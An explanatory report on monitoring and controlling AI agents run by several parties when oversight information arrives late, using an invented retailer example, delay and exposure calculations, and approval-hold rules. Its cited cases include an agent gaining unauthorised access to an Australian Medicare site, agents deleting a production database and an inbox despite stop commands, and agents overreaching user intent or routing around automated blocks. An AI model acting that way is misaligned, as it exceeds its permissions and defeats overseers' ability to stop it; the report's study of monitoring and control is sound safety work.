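# Overseeing AI systems run by several parties when monitoring information arrives late

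## Who runs the system, and what each party sees

A company that uses artificial intelligence to answer its customers usually rents a model from another firm, often through a cloud company that owns the machines, and connects the model to its own records and payment systems. These connections make the model an agent, a program that takes actions such as paying out money as well as producing text. Overseeing an agent means finding out what it did, judging whether that was acceptable, and stopping or correcting it if it wasn't. When several organisations help run one agent, each holds some of the information the others need, and some of that information arrives late.

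The *provider* develops the model and supplies it to others. The *operator* runs the system in its own service (EU law calls this party the deployer and uses "operator" for everyone in the supply chain). The *cloud host* owns the computers the model runs on, and may be the provider or a separate company. A *regulator* is a public authority with legal power over the provider or the operator. An *affected party* is a person or organisation that does not run the agent but is affected by its actions.

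In an invented example that later sections reuse, an online retailer runs a customer-support agent on a provider's model. The retailer is the operator, and its customers are affected parties. The agent works around the clock, issues 120 refunds an hour averaging $50, and can delete customer accounts. A mistaken refund costs the retailer about $50, which it may recover, but a mistaken deletion may permanently destroy a customer's order history.

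### What each party normally sees

An *oversight signal* is any information that shows a party what the system did or whether it did harm, such as a log, an alert, a complaint or a report. The retailer has the most complete set of signals for any single case, including the conversation, the tool calls (structured requests the model sends to the retailer's software to pay a refund or delete an account), the payment record and any complaint that follows. But it has no other shop's records to compare these with, so it cannot tell whether the same model is making the same mistake elsewhere.

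The provider, by contrast, sees activity across many operators but little detail about the consequences for any of them. OpenAI, for example, by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse by the businesses that build on its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect. OpenAI also holds account, usage and billing data. A provider with such logs can see the model's refund request and whatever the retailer's software reports back to the model, but not the warehouse record showing that the goods were never returned.

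A separate cloud host can further limit what the provider sees. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers other firms' models through its Bedrock service. It copies each provider's software into accounts the provider cannot access, so the provider generally cannot see the logs or customers' prompts.

Regulators normally see none of this traffic. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe market-surveillance bodies as working mainly from media reports and public disclosures. Regulators can also draw on complaints and the reports that some laws require companies to file. The affected party may be the first to notice a problem. For example, a customer whose account has been deleted will find out at her next login, although she may not know that a software agent deleted it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI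 cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The figure does not carry over directly to a support agent, because those incidents were faults in cloud services and the people who reported them were not necessarily customers, but it is still evidence against relying on automated alerts alone.

### Why no party sees everything

Privacy terms are one reason. Many businesses with confidential data want "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that its staff cannot review the content under these terms. A bank has good reasons to want this, but it prevents the provider from looking back at earlier conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews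 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. Neither question necessarily looks alarming on its own.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first made the opposite choice. Under its *Covered Models* terms, it keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, on every platform that offers them. According to a passage from its risk report that Axios quoted, the company expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at some risk. It presumably accepted that risk because it thought the stored data was valuable.

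By September 2026 the two companies' approaches had become more similar. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing runs automated checks across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or in encrypted storage to which the customer holds the keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026, in which flags go straight to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them. In both designs the customer, as operator, keeps the evidence, while the provider knows how the model works and can change it. How soon anyone understands a flag then depends on how quickly the operator's staff open it and whether they share it. Neither announcement gives a detection rate, so it is unclear how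 much these systems catch compared with a provider that reads its own logs.

The terms also change quickly, so a retailer that works out who can read its agent's conversations may well have the wrong answer four months later. In June 2026, anyone using Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock had to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, subject to human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Data from earlier models had stayed inside AWS. AWS now labels that sharing mode "legacy" and describes another in which its own staff do any required review and the provider receives nothing. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promises eligible customers of its European cloud zero retention until the end of 2026 and retention of up to 30 days after that.

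Some records never reach the operator or the provider. An agent may call a payment processor, a courier or an outside tool server, and OpenAI's documentation warns that data sent to such third parties falls under their own retention policies. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that signals are scattered across partner companies, cloud hosts and downstream developers, and that no single actor can see all of them. They reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, explicitly described a way of tracing outputs or behaviour downstream. Published frameworks are an imperfect guide to what companies do internally, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports similar gaps. It draws on the institute's workshops with about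 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists poor sharing of incident information and the difficulty of logging across distributed infrastructure among the obstacles, and treats the question of who should do the monitoring as unsettled.

When an operator downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the provider sees none of the prompts or outputs and cannot scan them or cut off access. Unless the operator keeps logs and shares them, the provider learns of a fault the same way the public does.

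### Oversight as a loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a loop. People monitor the system, assess the risk in what they find, decide whether to act, and intervene if they must. They then monitor how the intervention changes what the system does. If the monitoring information is old, the intervention responds to a situation that has passed.

Several such loops can run around one agent. At the retailer, a supervisor who spots a strange refund and reverses it is doing what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. An engineer who finds, in a week of data, that the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy and rewrites its instructions is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses complaints to demand a change is doing compliance oversight. People in one loop can warn those in another when they cannot fix the problem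 themselves. Each handover between companies takes time, which adds to the *delay*, the time between an action and the moment when a party able to respond learns of it.

Under the framework, monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Availability fails when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems", and the retailer can face all three problems at once. A zero-retention agreement hides the faulty conversation from the provider's staff. A customer who shops twice a year discovers months later that her account was deleted. The retailer has the refund record and a warehouse contractor has the returns record, and only someone who compares them can see that the agent is issuing refunds for returns that never arrived.

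To intervene, an overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. There must also be a feasible action that addresses the risk without unacceptable downsides. A night-shift employee may understand what the agent is doing but lack permission to switch it off. The provider could cut off the retailer's access, but that would end support for every customer and would not restore any deleted accounts.

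These preconditions reflect the judgment of a group of researchers who met at a seminar in 2025, and nobody has yet measured whether systems that satisfy them cause less harm. The group tried its planning template on four uses of AI, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two formally appointed overseers would take responsibility. This is decent evidence that the template's questions are worth asking, but it doesn't show how much answering them improves safety.

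### Overseeing a system and controlling it

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that policy writers often confuse overseeing an agent with controlling it. Under the paper's definitions, control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failure, while oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. Oversight often works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid the next one. The retailer's payment software applies a control when it rejects any refund above $200, and this works whether or not anyone is watching. A weekly audit of refunds is oversight, and so is an alert about an unusual number of deletions. The alert prevents nothing until somebody responds by disabling the deletion tool. The paper argues more generally that any oversight meant to prevent harm must end in a control.

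Gaube and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, since they count a person who overrides an output in real time as an overseer. The disagreement is partly about where a system ends. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated factory line with a human quality inspector, which one can treat as a machine plus outside oversight or as a single system with a control inside it. From here on, *oversight* means the whole loop and *control* means a limit or switch that acts on the agent directly. The distinction matters because delays harm them differently. A $200 limit still holds if every report arrives a month late, though it may turn out to be the wrong limit, but when an audit arrives a month late, a month of refunds has already gone unchecked.

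### Three speeds of monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers monitor at several speeds. Filters and fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs while the model is responding, so they can block an action before it takes effect. Soon afterwards, slower classifiers analyze the flagged interactions more thoroughly. Other monitors periodically review stored logs in bulk for failures that the fast checks cannot detect.

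The retailer can copy this arrangement. Its payment software can place a *hold* on a refund, which stops it from taking effect until a person or system has verified it. A second model can check each refund conversation ten minutes later, and an accountant can compare refunds with returned goods at the end of the month. The last two are *after-the-fact review*, meaning checks made after an action has taken effect.

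Slow checks have more computing time than fast ones and, above all, more context, so better engineering will not make them redundant. Anthropic defends its retention rule by arguing that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction alone and then discarding it is not enough. Ordinary errors can be just as hard to spot one at a time. One refund without a returned parcel looks like a courtesy to a good customer, while four hundred in a week look like a fault. Gathering this context takes time, and a retailer that used only fast checks would miss problems that show up only in bulk.

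### The retailer's agent after a minute, a day and a month

Suppose the agent begins refunding some customers for goods they never returned, and deleting the accounts of a few who only asked to stop receiving emails. The retailer compares refunds with warehouse records once a month. The provider stores conversations for 30 days.

| Time since the fault began | Retailer | Provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
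| One minute (2 refunds, $100) | Has log entries that look normal and that nobody has read | Has one or two polite conversations with no sign of misuse | Knows nothing |
| One day (2,880 refunds, $144,000) | Has an unremarkable daily total and perhaps a first complaint about a missing account | Has the conversations in storage and no reason to open them | Knows nothing, unless a customer has complained |
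| 30 days (86,400 refunds, $4.32 million) | Finds refunds without matching returns, and has a file of complaints | Hears from the retailer, if the retailer calls | May have complaints, a press story or a report from the retailer |

The sums include both proper and improper refunds, so they give only an upper bound on the money lost, and they don't cover the deleted accounts. The monthly comparison also reveals the fault just as the provider's copies of the first bad conversations reach their 30-day limit. Under zero retention, the provider would have had no copies, so the only record of how the trouble started would be whatever the retailer had kept.

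## Measuring the delay from action to response

If a retailer takes 30 days to discover a refund fault, that total does not show what caused the delay. Its logs may have been poor, or they may have been fine but never compared with the warehouse records. Or an employee may have noticed the fault in the first week and spent the next three trying to convince her manager that it was real. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so the retailer has to divide the delay into stages and measure how long each one took.

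### The stages of a delay

In the table below, the retailer checks its refunds during the day, and an outside contractor holds the switch for the refund tool.

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 9.00 am | The agent pays its first refund for goods that never came back |
| Record | 9.10 am | The payment reaches a database that staff can search |
| Detection | 12.10 pm | An automatic check flags too many refunds without parcels |
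| Verification | 1.00 pm | An employee compares twenty refunds with warehouse scans and confirms the fault |
| Notice | 1.15 pm | She emails the contractor |
| Reading and checking | 2.45 pm | The contractor, who opened the email at 2.30, reproduces the fault |
| Response | 3.00 pm | The contractor disables the refund tool |

The delay ends at 2.45 pm, when somebody able to stop the agent learns of the fault. The remaining 15 minutes are the response time. Detection took three hours, longer than any other stage, but it may not be the easiest stage to shorten. The email lay unread for an hour and a quarter, and a phone call would have removed most of that wait with almost no effort.

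Stages can also overlap. The contractor could have disabled the tool at 2.30 and reproduced the fault afterwards. The retailer should therefore record when each event happened, not only how long each department says it spent.

### From delay to exposure

*Exposure* is the number or value of actions that take effect before a response can stop them. If the agent acts at a steady rate, the exposure is that rate multiplied by the delay, plus any response time:

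exposure = actions per hour × (delay + response time)

At 120 refunds an hour, the retailer makes 720 refunds in six hours, worth $36,000 at $50 each. If 5% of them are wrong, it has made 36 mistaken refunds worth $1,800. But it rarely knows the error rate in advance, so it is safer to plan for all 720 refunds and estimate the loss from the mistaken ones afterward.

Account deletions need a separate calculation because a lost order history and a $50 refund can't be meaningfully added together. If the agent deletes two accounts an hour, twelve customers lose their accounts in the same six hours.

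Periodic checks add a delay that depends on when a fault starts. If checks run every 24 hours and a fault starts at a random time, the next check comes 12 hours later on average and 24 hours later at worst. For the retailer, that means an average of 1,440 refunds, and up to 2,880, before anyone has verified the fault.

An agent that normally issues 120 refunds an hour may also issue them much faster when it malfunctions. If the payment software accepts up to 1,000 an hour, the worst case over six hours is 6,000 refunds.

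### The Medicare case

One case from 2026 is unusually well dated. An internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the site, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

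According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI described the work as an internal evaluation. OpenAI was therefore both provider and operator, and Services Australia was the affected party. An agent run by a customer would normally involve at least one more handover.

In November 2026 the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come from Information Age's account of those documents, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

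| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email and begin to assess it | Almost 36 hours |
| 14 September | They begin initial validation | 3 days, including a weekend |
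| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 1 day |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it, nine days after the email | 4 days |

Detection took the longest, and OpenAI was best placed to shorten it. The company found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it presumably had a record all along but had not looked at it. An earlier review, or one that started with the runs in which agents could reach outside websites, might have saved weeks. Services Australia could in principle have noticed the intrusion on its own servers. According to AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, the government's inquiry will also examine why Australian security agencies didn't notice it.

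The 54 days are an upper limit on the detection time, since the documents show only that OpenAI had noted the incident *by* 12 August. If OpenAI noted it earlier, detection was quicker and the wait before the email was longer.

That wait of at least 29 days is harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". Reconstructing what an agent did is slow, and a company may reasonably want to get the facts right before writing to a foreign government. But Services Australia didn't need all the facts to start examining its own server. Once its staff opened the email, they confirmed the flaw in about four days, over a weekend. A short message in August marked "unconfirmed" would probably have let them do this weeks sooner.

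The agency's delays were shorter but also avoidable. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off address. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Daily checks don't fully explain the wait of almost 36 hours. A check every 24 hours would have reached the email by 2.42 am on Friday at the latest, so either Thursday's check missed it or the checks were further apart than Gallagher's description suggests.

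Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done with it until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. A log with a single line marked "verified" would hide the difference between confirming the flaw and knowing how the agent had used it. Agency staff did not wait for that certainty and were already repairing and hardening the system on 14 September. Since they could still confirm the flaw a day later, it had probably been open for 88 days to anyone else who found it.

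OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the agent accessed the portal. Tom's Hardware and others reported 84 days, apparently by counting from the American date of the access (18 June) to the Australian date of the email (10 September). The access and the email fell on 19 June and 10 September in eastern Australia, and on 18 June and 9 September in California, so the count is 83 days in either place. A one-day error hardly matters here, but if a company has 24 hours to report an incident, the same error could change whether the report counts as late.

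### How typical are long delays?

OpenAI has also reported a much shorter delay. In March 2026, the company said that an automated monitor reviews its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor, a language model, reads the agents' tool calls and written reasoning, assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity, and alerts staff. Over five months, it had covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

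The 30 minutes begin when an interaction ends, not when the agent acts. If a coding session lasts six hours and the agent does something harmful in the first minute, the review may come nearly six and a half hours later, and only then does the human investigation start. OpenAI acknowledged that a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful and might eventually allow it to check actions before the agent takes them. The figure also applies to coding agents in standard internal deployments, whereas the Medicare agent was researching health spending in an evaluation. The 30 minutes are therefore consistent with the 54 days, but they don't measure how quickly OpenAI notices problems in general.

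*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents from two databases. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, somebody could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. One incident can fall into both groups, so we can't add them and conclude that 212 incidents involved a delay.

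Somebody eventually found each of the 152 failures, or they would not be in a database. For example, an academic outside the consultancy Deloitte spotted invented references in its A$440,000 report to the Australian government, but only after publication.

Of the 60 incidents that people saw too late to stop, 54 involved agents with high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while its user delegated, approved or watched. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The exposure formula helps little here, because a single action did the damage and no realistic improvement in monitoring would have brought the delay below nine seconds. In another incident, a financial firm's system logged an export of 45,000 customer records only after the data had left.

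Wang and colleagues caution that their counts describe what journalists and the public documented, and do not estimate how often each failure happens. Both databases also omit how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, so one cannot calculate exposure from them.

Companies' internal records avoid some of these problems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, the figure cited earlier, but only 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Generative-AI incidents also took about 72% longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 units of time against 0.65. Company policy kept the real durations secret, so outsiders cannot convert these units into hours. The researchers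 link the slower response partly to the human reports, which often went to the wrong team first.

The generative-AI services were new, which may explain part of the difference. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The data end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

One monitor in the study shows how an alarm's design can make it slow or silent. It reports a service as unhealthy when more than 4% of calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. Suppose traffic is steady, nothing was failing before, and a fraction *p* of calls begins to fail. After *t* minutes, the failure rate over the past hour is *p* × *t*/60, so the alarm sounds after 2.4/*p* minutes. This takes less than two and a half minutes if every call fails, and half an hour if 8% fail. If 3% fail, the alarm never sounds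 because the hourly failure rate stays below 4%.

A retailer with the same rule could make 86 mistaken refunds a day, worth about $4,300, without triggering an alert. It could lower the threshold, but then its staff would spend more time on false alarms, which were already more common for Microsoft's generative-AI services (11.0%) than for its other services (3.8%).

### Finding delays before an incident

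The evidence so far comes from delays that had already caused harm. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding such delays before they cause harm. It treats a system as a loop in which a controller, such as a supervisor, sends commands to a process and receives information back. A *sensor* is whatever carries the information, and an *actuator* is whatever carries out the commands. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI.

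An analyst first identifies the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws the control loop. For each command, she asks how it could be unsafe. A supervisor may fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, she looks for the causes of each case.

For the retailer, one loss is a customer's order history, one dangerous state is an agent that can delete accounts while misreading requests, and the relevant command is to disable the deletion tool. Suppose the supervisor gives this command two days late. The analyst then works around the loop:

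- The information may have arrived late, as it will if customers' complaints are the only sensor.
- The decision may have come late, perhaps because the night shift had to wait for somebody with permission to act.
- The command may have taken effect late. If the agent has already sent fifty deletions to a queue, disabling the tool may not cancel them.

Ordinary monitoring statistics tend to leave out the delay between deciding to act and the action taking effect, because measurement often stops at the decision. Wang and colleagues describe a director of alignment at Meta who watched an agent start deleting the emails in her inbox. She noticed at once and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, without effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Her detection time was close to zero, so a dashboard that recorded only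 detection would have shown the episode as a success.

The question about duration reveals a different mistake. A supervisor can disable the tool in time but still lose accounts by restoring it before anyone has found the cause.

Barrett and colleagues add that an AI system may work faster than its human controller can respond, so the controller has to predict rather than just react. They doubt that people will predict a complex system well. Their detailed analysis covers a single loop with a human controller and leaves out regulators and higher management, and they tried the method on an invented intelligence agency. Using it for an operator, a provider and a regulator means drawing a loop for each and examining the messages between them. This seems a natural extension, but their paper doesn't test it. They also don't claim that the method finds every hazard.

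The analysis also needs repeating. Following Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the approach, Barrett and colleagues warn that controls often decay when nothing has gone wrong for a while. For example, an on-call number that worked in spring may belong to somebody who left in summer, and a test call is a quick way to check.

### How measurements mislead

Suppose the retailer has ten faults in a year, and stops nine after an hour each and the tenth after 30 days. The median time is one hour. The mean is about 73 hours, which is not close to the length of any of the ten. The nine short faults account for 1,080 refunds and the long one for 86,400, or nearly 99% of the total exposure. A manager who saw only the median would conclude that the system worked well, and one who tried to improve the typical case would be working on about 1% of the exposure. The retailer should therefore report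 the longest case and the total exposure alongside any average.

Leaving out unfinished cases makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues excluded active incidents because their records were incomplete. If the retailer did the same on day 20 of its long fault, it would report an average of one hour. It can avoid this by listing each open case with its age so far.

People also choose different events to mark the end of the delay. In the Microsoft records, code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious generative-AI incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. On-call engineers had little time and often preferred a quick remedy, such as returning to an earlier version. This is usually sensible, but an incident can then count as mitigated while the bug remains.

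Public authorities face the same difficulty. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes indicators for how quickly institutions keep up with robots and other AI systems that have bodies. The reporting indicators are how often reports arrive, how late they are, and what share of deployments they cover. The response indicator is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a formal review or a change in enforceable duties, rather than a public statement.

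Liu offers these indicators as a framework, without measurements, and is mainly concerned with effects on work, but they transfer fairly easily. In the Medicare case, Services Australia verified the flaw on 15 September and the prime minister announced a review on 24 September. If that review counts as a substantive response, the institutional delay was nine days. If only new legal duties count, the delay has not ended, since the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Neither measure includes the 88 days before verification, so a government could score well on this indicator while learning of every incident about three months late. Liu similarly notes that an authority may respond promptly to the cases it sees but see very few of those that occur.

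Incidents that nobody finds have no measured delay. Wang and colleagues note that these incidents and failures that companies catch internally rarely enter the public record. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees and the monitor may overlook the same things. The company said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real use. It also said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. For ten million runs, 0.1% would be 10,000 runs.

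An organisation can get some idea of what its checks miss by planting faults. If the retailer inserts twenty fake refunds without returns and its checks find fifteen, it has a rough detection rate of 75% and fifteen measured delays. People tend to plant the kinds of faults they have already thought of, so the detection rate for real faults may well be lower.

Near misses are another source of evidence. When an employee catches a mistaken deletion just before it takes effect, there is no harm to report, but the retailer learns that the agent makes this mistake and that only luck prevented a loss. Established high-risk industries collect such cases systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, so for now a retailer that wants these records must keep them itself.

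## Choosing which actions wait for approval

If the retailer held every deletion until someone had checked it, it could catch mistakes without relying on luck, but customers would wait longer and it would have to pay someone to check many requests that were fine. It therefore has to decide which actions to hold and which to let through and review afterwards.

### When a check is worth the wait

A check prevents harm only when the action is harmful and the check catches it. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *m* the share of harmful actions that the check misses, and *H* the harm that remains if the retailer finds the mistake only after its usual delay. On average the check prevents *p*(1 − *m*)*H* of harm per action, so the retailer should hold an action when

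cost of waiting < *p* × (1 − *m*) × *H*

Waiting for approval takes up the reviewer's time and inconveniences the customer. With plausible figures, the rule implies that one of the retailer's two main actions should wait for approval and the other should go ahead without it.

| | Refund | Account deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share the check misses (*m*) | 10% | 10% |
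| Harm remaining after the usual delay (*H*) | $10 | $5,000 |
| Value of the check | $0.09 | $22.50 |
| Cost of waiting | $2 | $5 |
| Decision | Proceed, review later | Hold |

*H* is only $10 for the refund because the retailer usually recovers most of the $50. The $5,000 for a deletion includes the customer's losses from no longer having her receipts and warranties. The retailer may be tempted to leave those losses out, since it doesn't pay for them.

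Rough estimates are enough to decide which actions to hold. Holding deletions is worthwhile if more than about one in 900 (0.11%) is harmful, so the decision is the same whether the true rate is 0.5% or 0.3%. A $2 check on refunds would be worthwhile only if a mistaken refund left more than about $222 of harm, and a $50 refund can't cause that much.

The rule has no term for harmless actions that the check refuses by mistake. If *f* is the share of harmless actions it refuses and *R* is the cost of each refusal, the retailer should hold when

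cost of waiting + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* < *p* × (1 − *m*) × *H*

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured values for *m* and *f*. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces human approval of its riskier actions with an automated check. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

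Suppose the retailer's check performed equally well and wrongly refusing a deletion cost $50 in staff time and complaints. These refusals would add $0.20 to the $5 cost of waiting, and the higher miss rate would lower the value of the check to $20.75. The retailer should still hold deletions. If wrongly refusing a refund costs $100 because the customer shops elsewhere afterwards, however, wrongful refusals would cost about $0.40 per refund. That is more than four times the harm the check prevents, so even a free, instant check would lose the retailer money.

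Anthropic's check runs in two stages. A fast filter misses only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but flags 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower stage then re-examines the flagged actions and clears most of them, which lets a few more overreaching actions through. For the retailer's deletions, adding the slower stage is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal costs more than about $32, assuming the extra stage adds no noticeable wait. Refusals also cost less when the agent can try something else. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another route, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

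### Estimating the chance of harm

The retailer can estimate *p* by testing the agent before launch, but a few successful trials are weak evidence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. One set simulates airline customer service, with refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt. The most common violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

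Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as probability times severity, as the hold rule does, but they leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare, severe harm. The hold rule has the same problem. Before any check, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $25 million of damage has an expected harm of $25, the same as the retailer's deletion. A retailer that could not survive a $25 million loss should hold that action regardless of the formula's result.

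If the agent reports doubt about an action, the retailer has good reason to hold it for approval, but the agent's confidence is a poor reason to skip a check. In the customer-service tasks, recent models had generally improved at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. In the other set of tasks, which covers web research and file handling, they had not improved, and some of the newest were worse.

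The retailer can also estimate *p* for narrower groups of actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight should depend on the particular action and its circumstances as well as its type, and that no existing enforcement system fully achieves this. The retailer can easily do a crude version by separating ambiguous requests from plain ones. Suppose 15% of deletions follow an ambiguous message, such as "take me off your list", and 3% of those are harmful, while only 0.05% are harmful when the customer has plainly asked for deletion. The overall rate is still about 0.5%, but a check is worth $135 for an ambiguous request and $2.25 for a plain one. The retailer should therefore hold only the ambiguous requests, which means its reviewers will see 85% fewer cases.

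### Delay and reversibility

The harm *H* depends on whether the retailer can reverse an action and whether it finds the mistake in time to do so. Suppose the retailer starts keeping deleted accounts in a backup for 14 days. Restoring one costs $100 in staff time, but after 14 days the account can't be recovered and the harm is $5,000. The other figures stay the same.

| When customers notice a mistaken deletion | Average *H* | Value of the check | Decision at a $5 cost of waiting |
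|---|---|---|---|
| All within 14 days | $100 | $0.45 | Proceed |
| One in five after 14 days | $1,080 | $4.86 | Proceed, narrowly |
| Half after 14 days | $2,550 | $11.48 | Hold |
| All after 14 days | $5,000 | $22.50 | Hold |

The retailer could avoid the hold by keeping the backup for 90 days or by emailing each customer when the agent deletes her account, so that she notices within days. Either may be cheaper than reviewing deletions for years.

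A long delay matters less for a single refund. Even if the retailer never recovered any of the $50, the check would be worth $0.45, less than the $2 it costs. A fault that produces many mistaken refunds can be expensive, but comparing refunds with warehouse records daily instead of monthly is a better remedy.

The share of actions that are irreversible varies widely between uses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, holding every irreversible action for approval would barely slow most agents. The share may be higher in other uses, though, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic also examined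 each call in isolation and often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

Deployed systems often sort actions by reversibility without calculating anything. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents read logs and edit files in the user's project freely, but wait for confirmation before submitting a workflow or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. The system always requires approval for writes outside the project because they could change the agent's own permissions. The retailer should likewise hold any action that would alter its $200 refund limit. Such a change may do no immediate harm, but every later estimate of *H* assumes that the limit is still in place.

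### Six responses to a proposed action

A reviewer can do more than approve or reject an action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) defines six choices, which the table applies to the retailer.

| Response | Effect on the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It proceeds | A $30 refund with a warehouse scan of the returned parcel |
| Monitor | It proceeds while someone watches the result | A $30 refund where the agent's summary of the complaint looks doubtful |
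| Require evidence | It waits for a named fact | A refund that still lacks the courier's scan |
| Escalate | It waits for a person with the authority to decide | A deletion after an ambiguous request |
| Pause | It waits until a condition clears | A refund during a change of returns policy, when nobody is sure which version applies |
| Deny | It does not proceed, and nobody may approve it | Deleting records that a court has ordered the retailer to keep |

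In this scheme, reversibility matters mainly when doubt remains after all the formal requirements are met. The controller, the software that chooses the response, may just monitor a doubtful action that the company can reverse, but it escalates one that the company can't. If evidence is missing, the controller requests it whether or not the action is reversible. If several problems arise at once, it applies the most restrictive response.

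Bhadane and colleagues treat undoing an effect as a separate operation. Denying a refund leaves the money where it was, but recovering one takes a new transaction, which needs its own authorisation and may fail if the customer has cancelled her card. Restoring a deleted account might overwrite a new one she has opened since. The retailer can't unsend an email, though it can send an apology. A retailer that listed "undo" as just the strictest response might let a doubtful action through, assuming it could always reverse it.

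Approvals can also go out of date while an action waits. Suppose that at 10 am a supervisor approves deleting a customer's account, at 11 the customer writes to say she only wanted fewer emails, and at noon the software deletes the account. Bhadane and colleagues propose recording the facts behind each approval, cancelling the approval if any of those facts changes, and checking the facts again immediately before the action.

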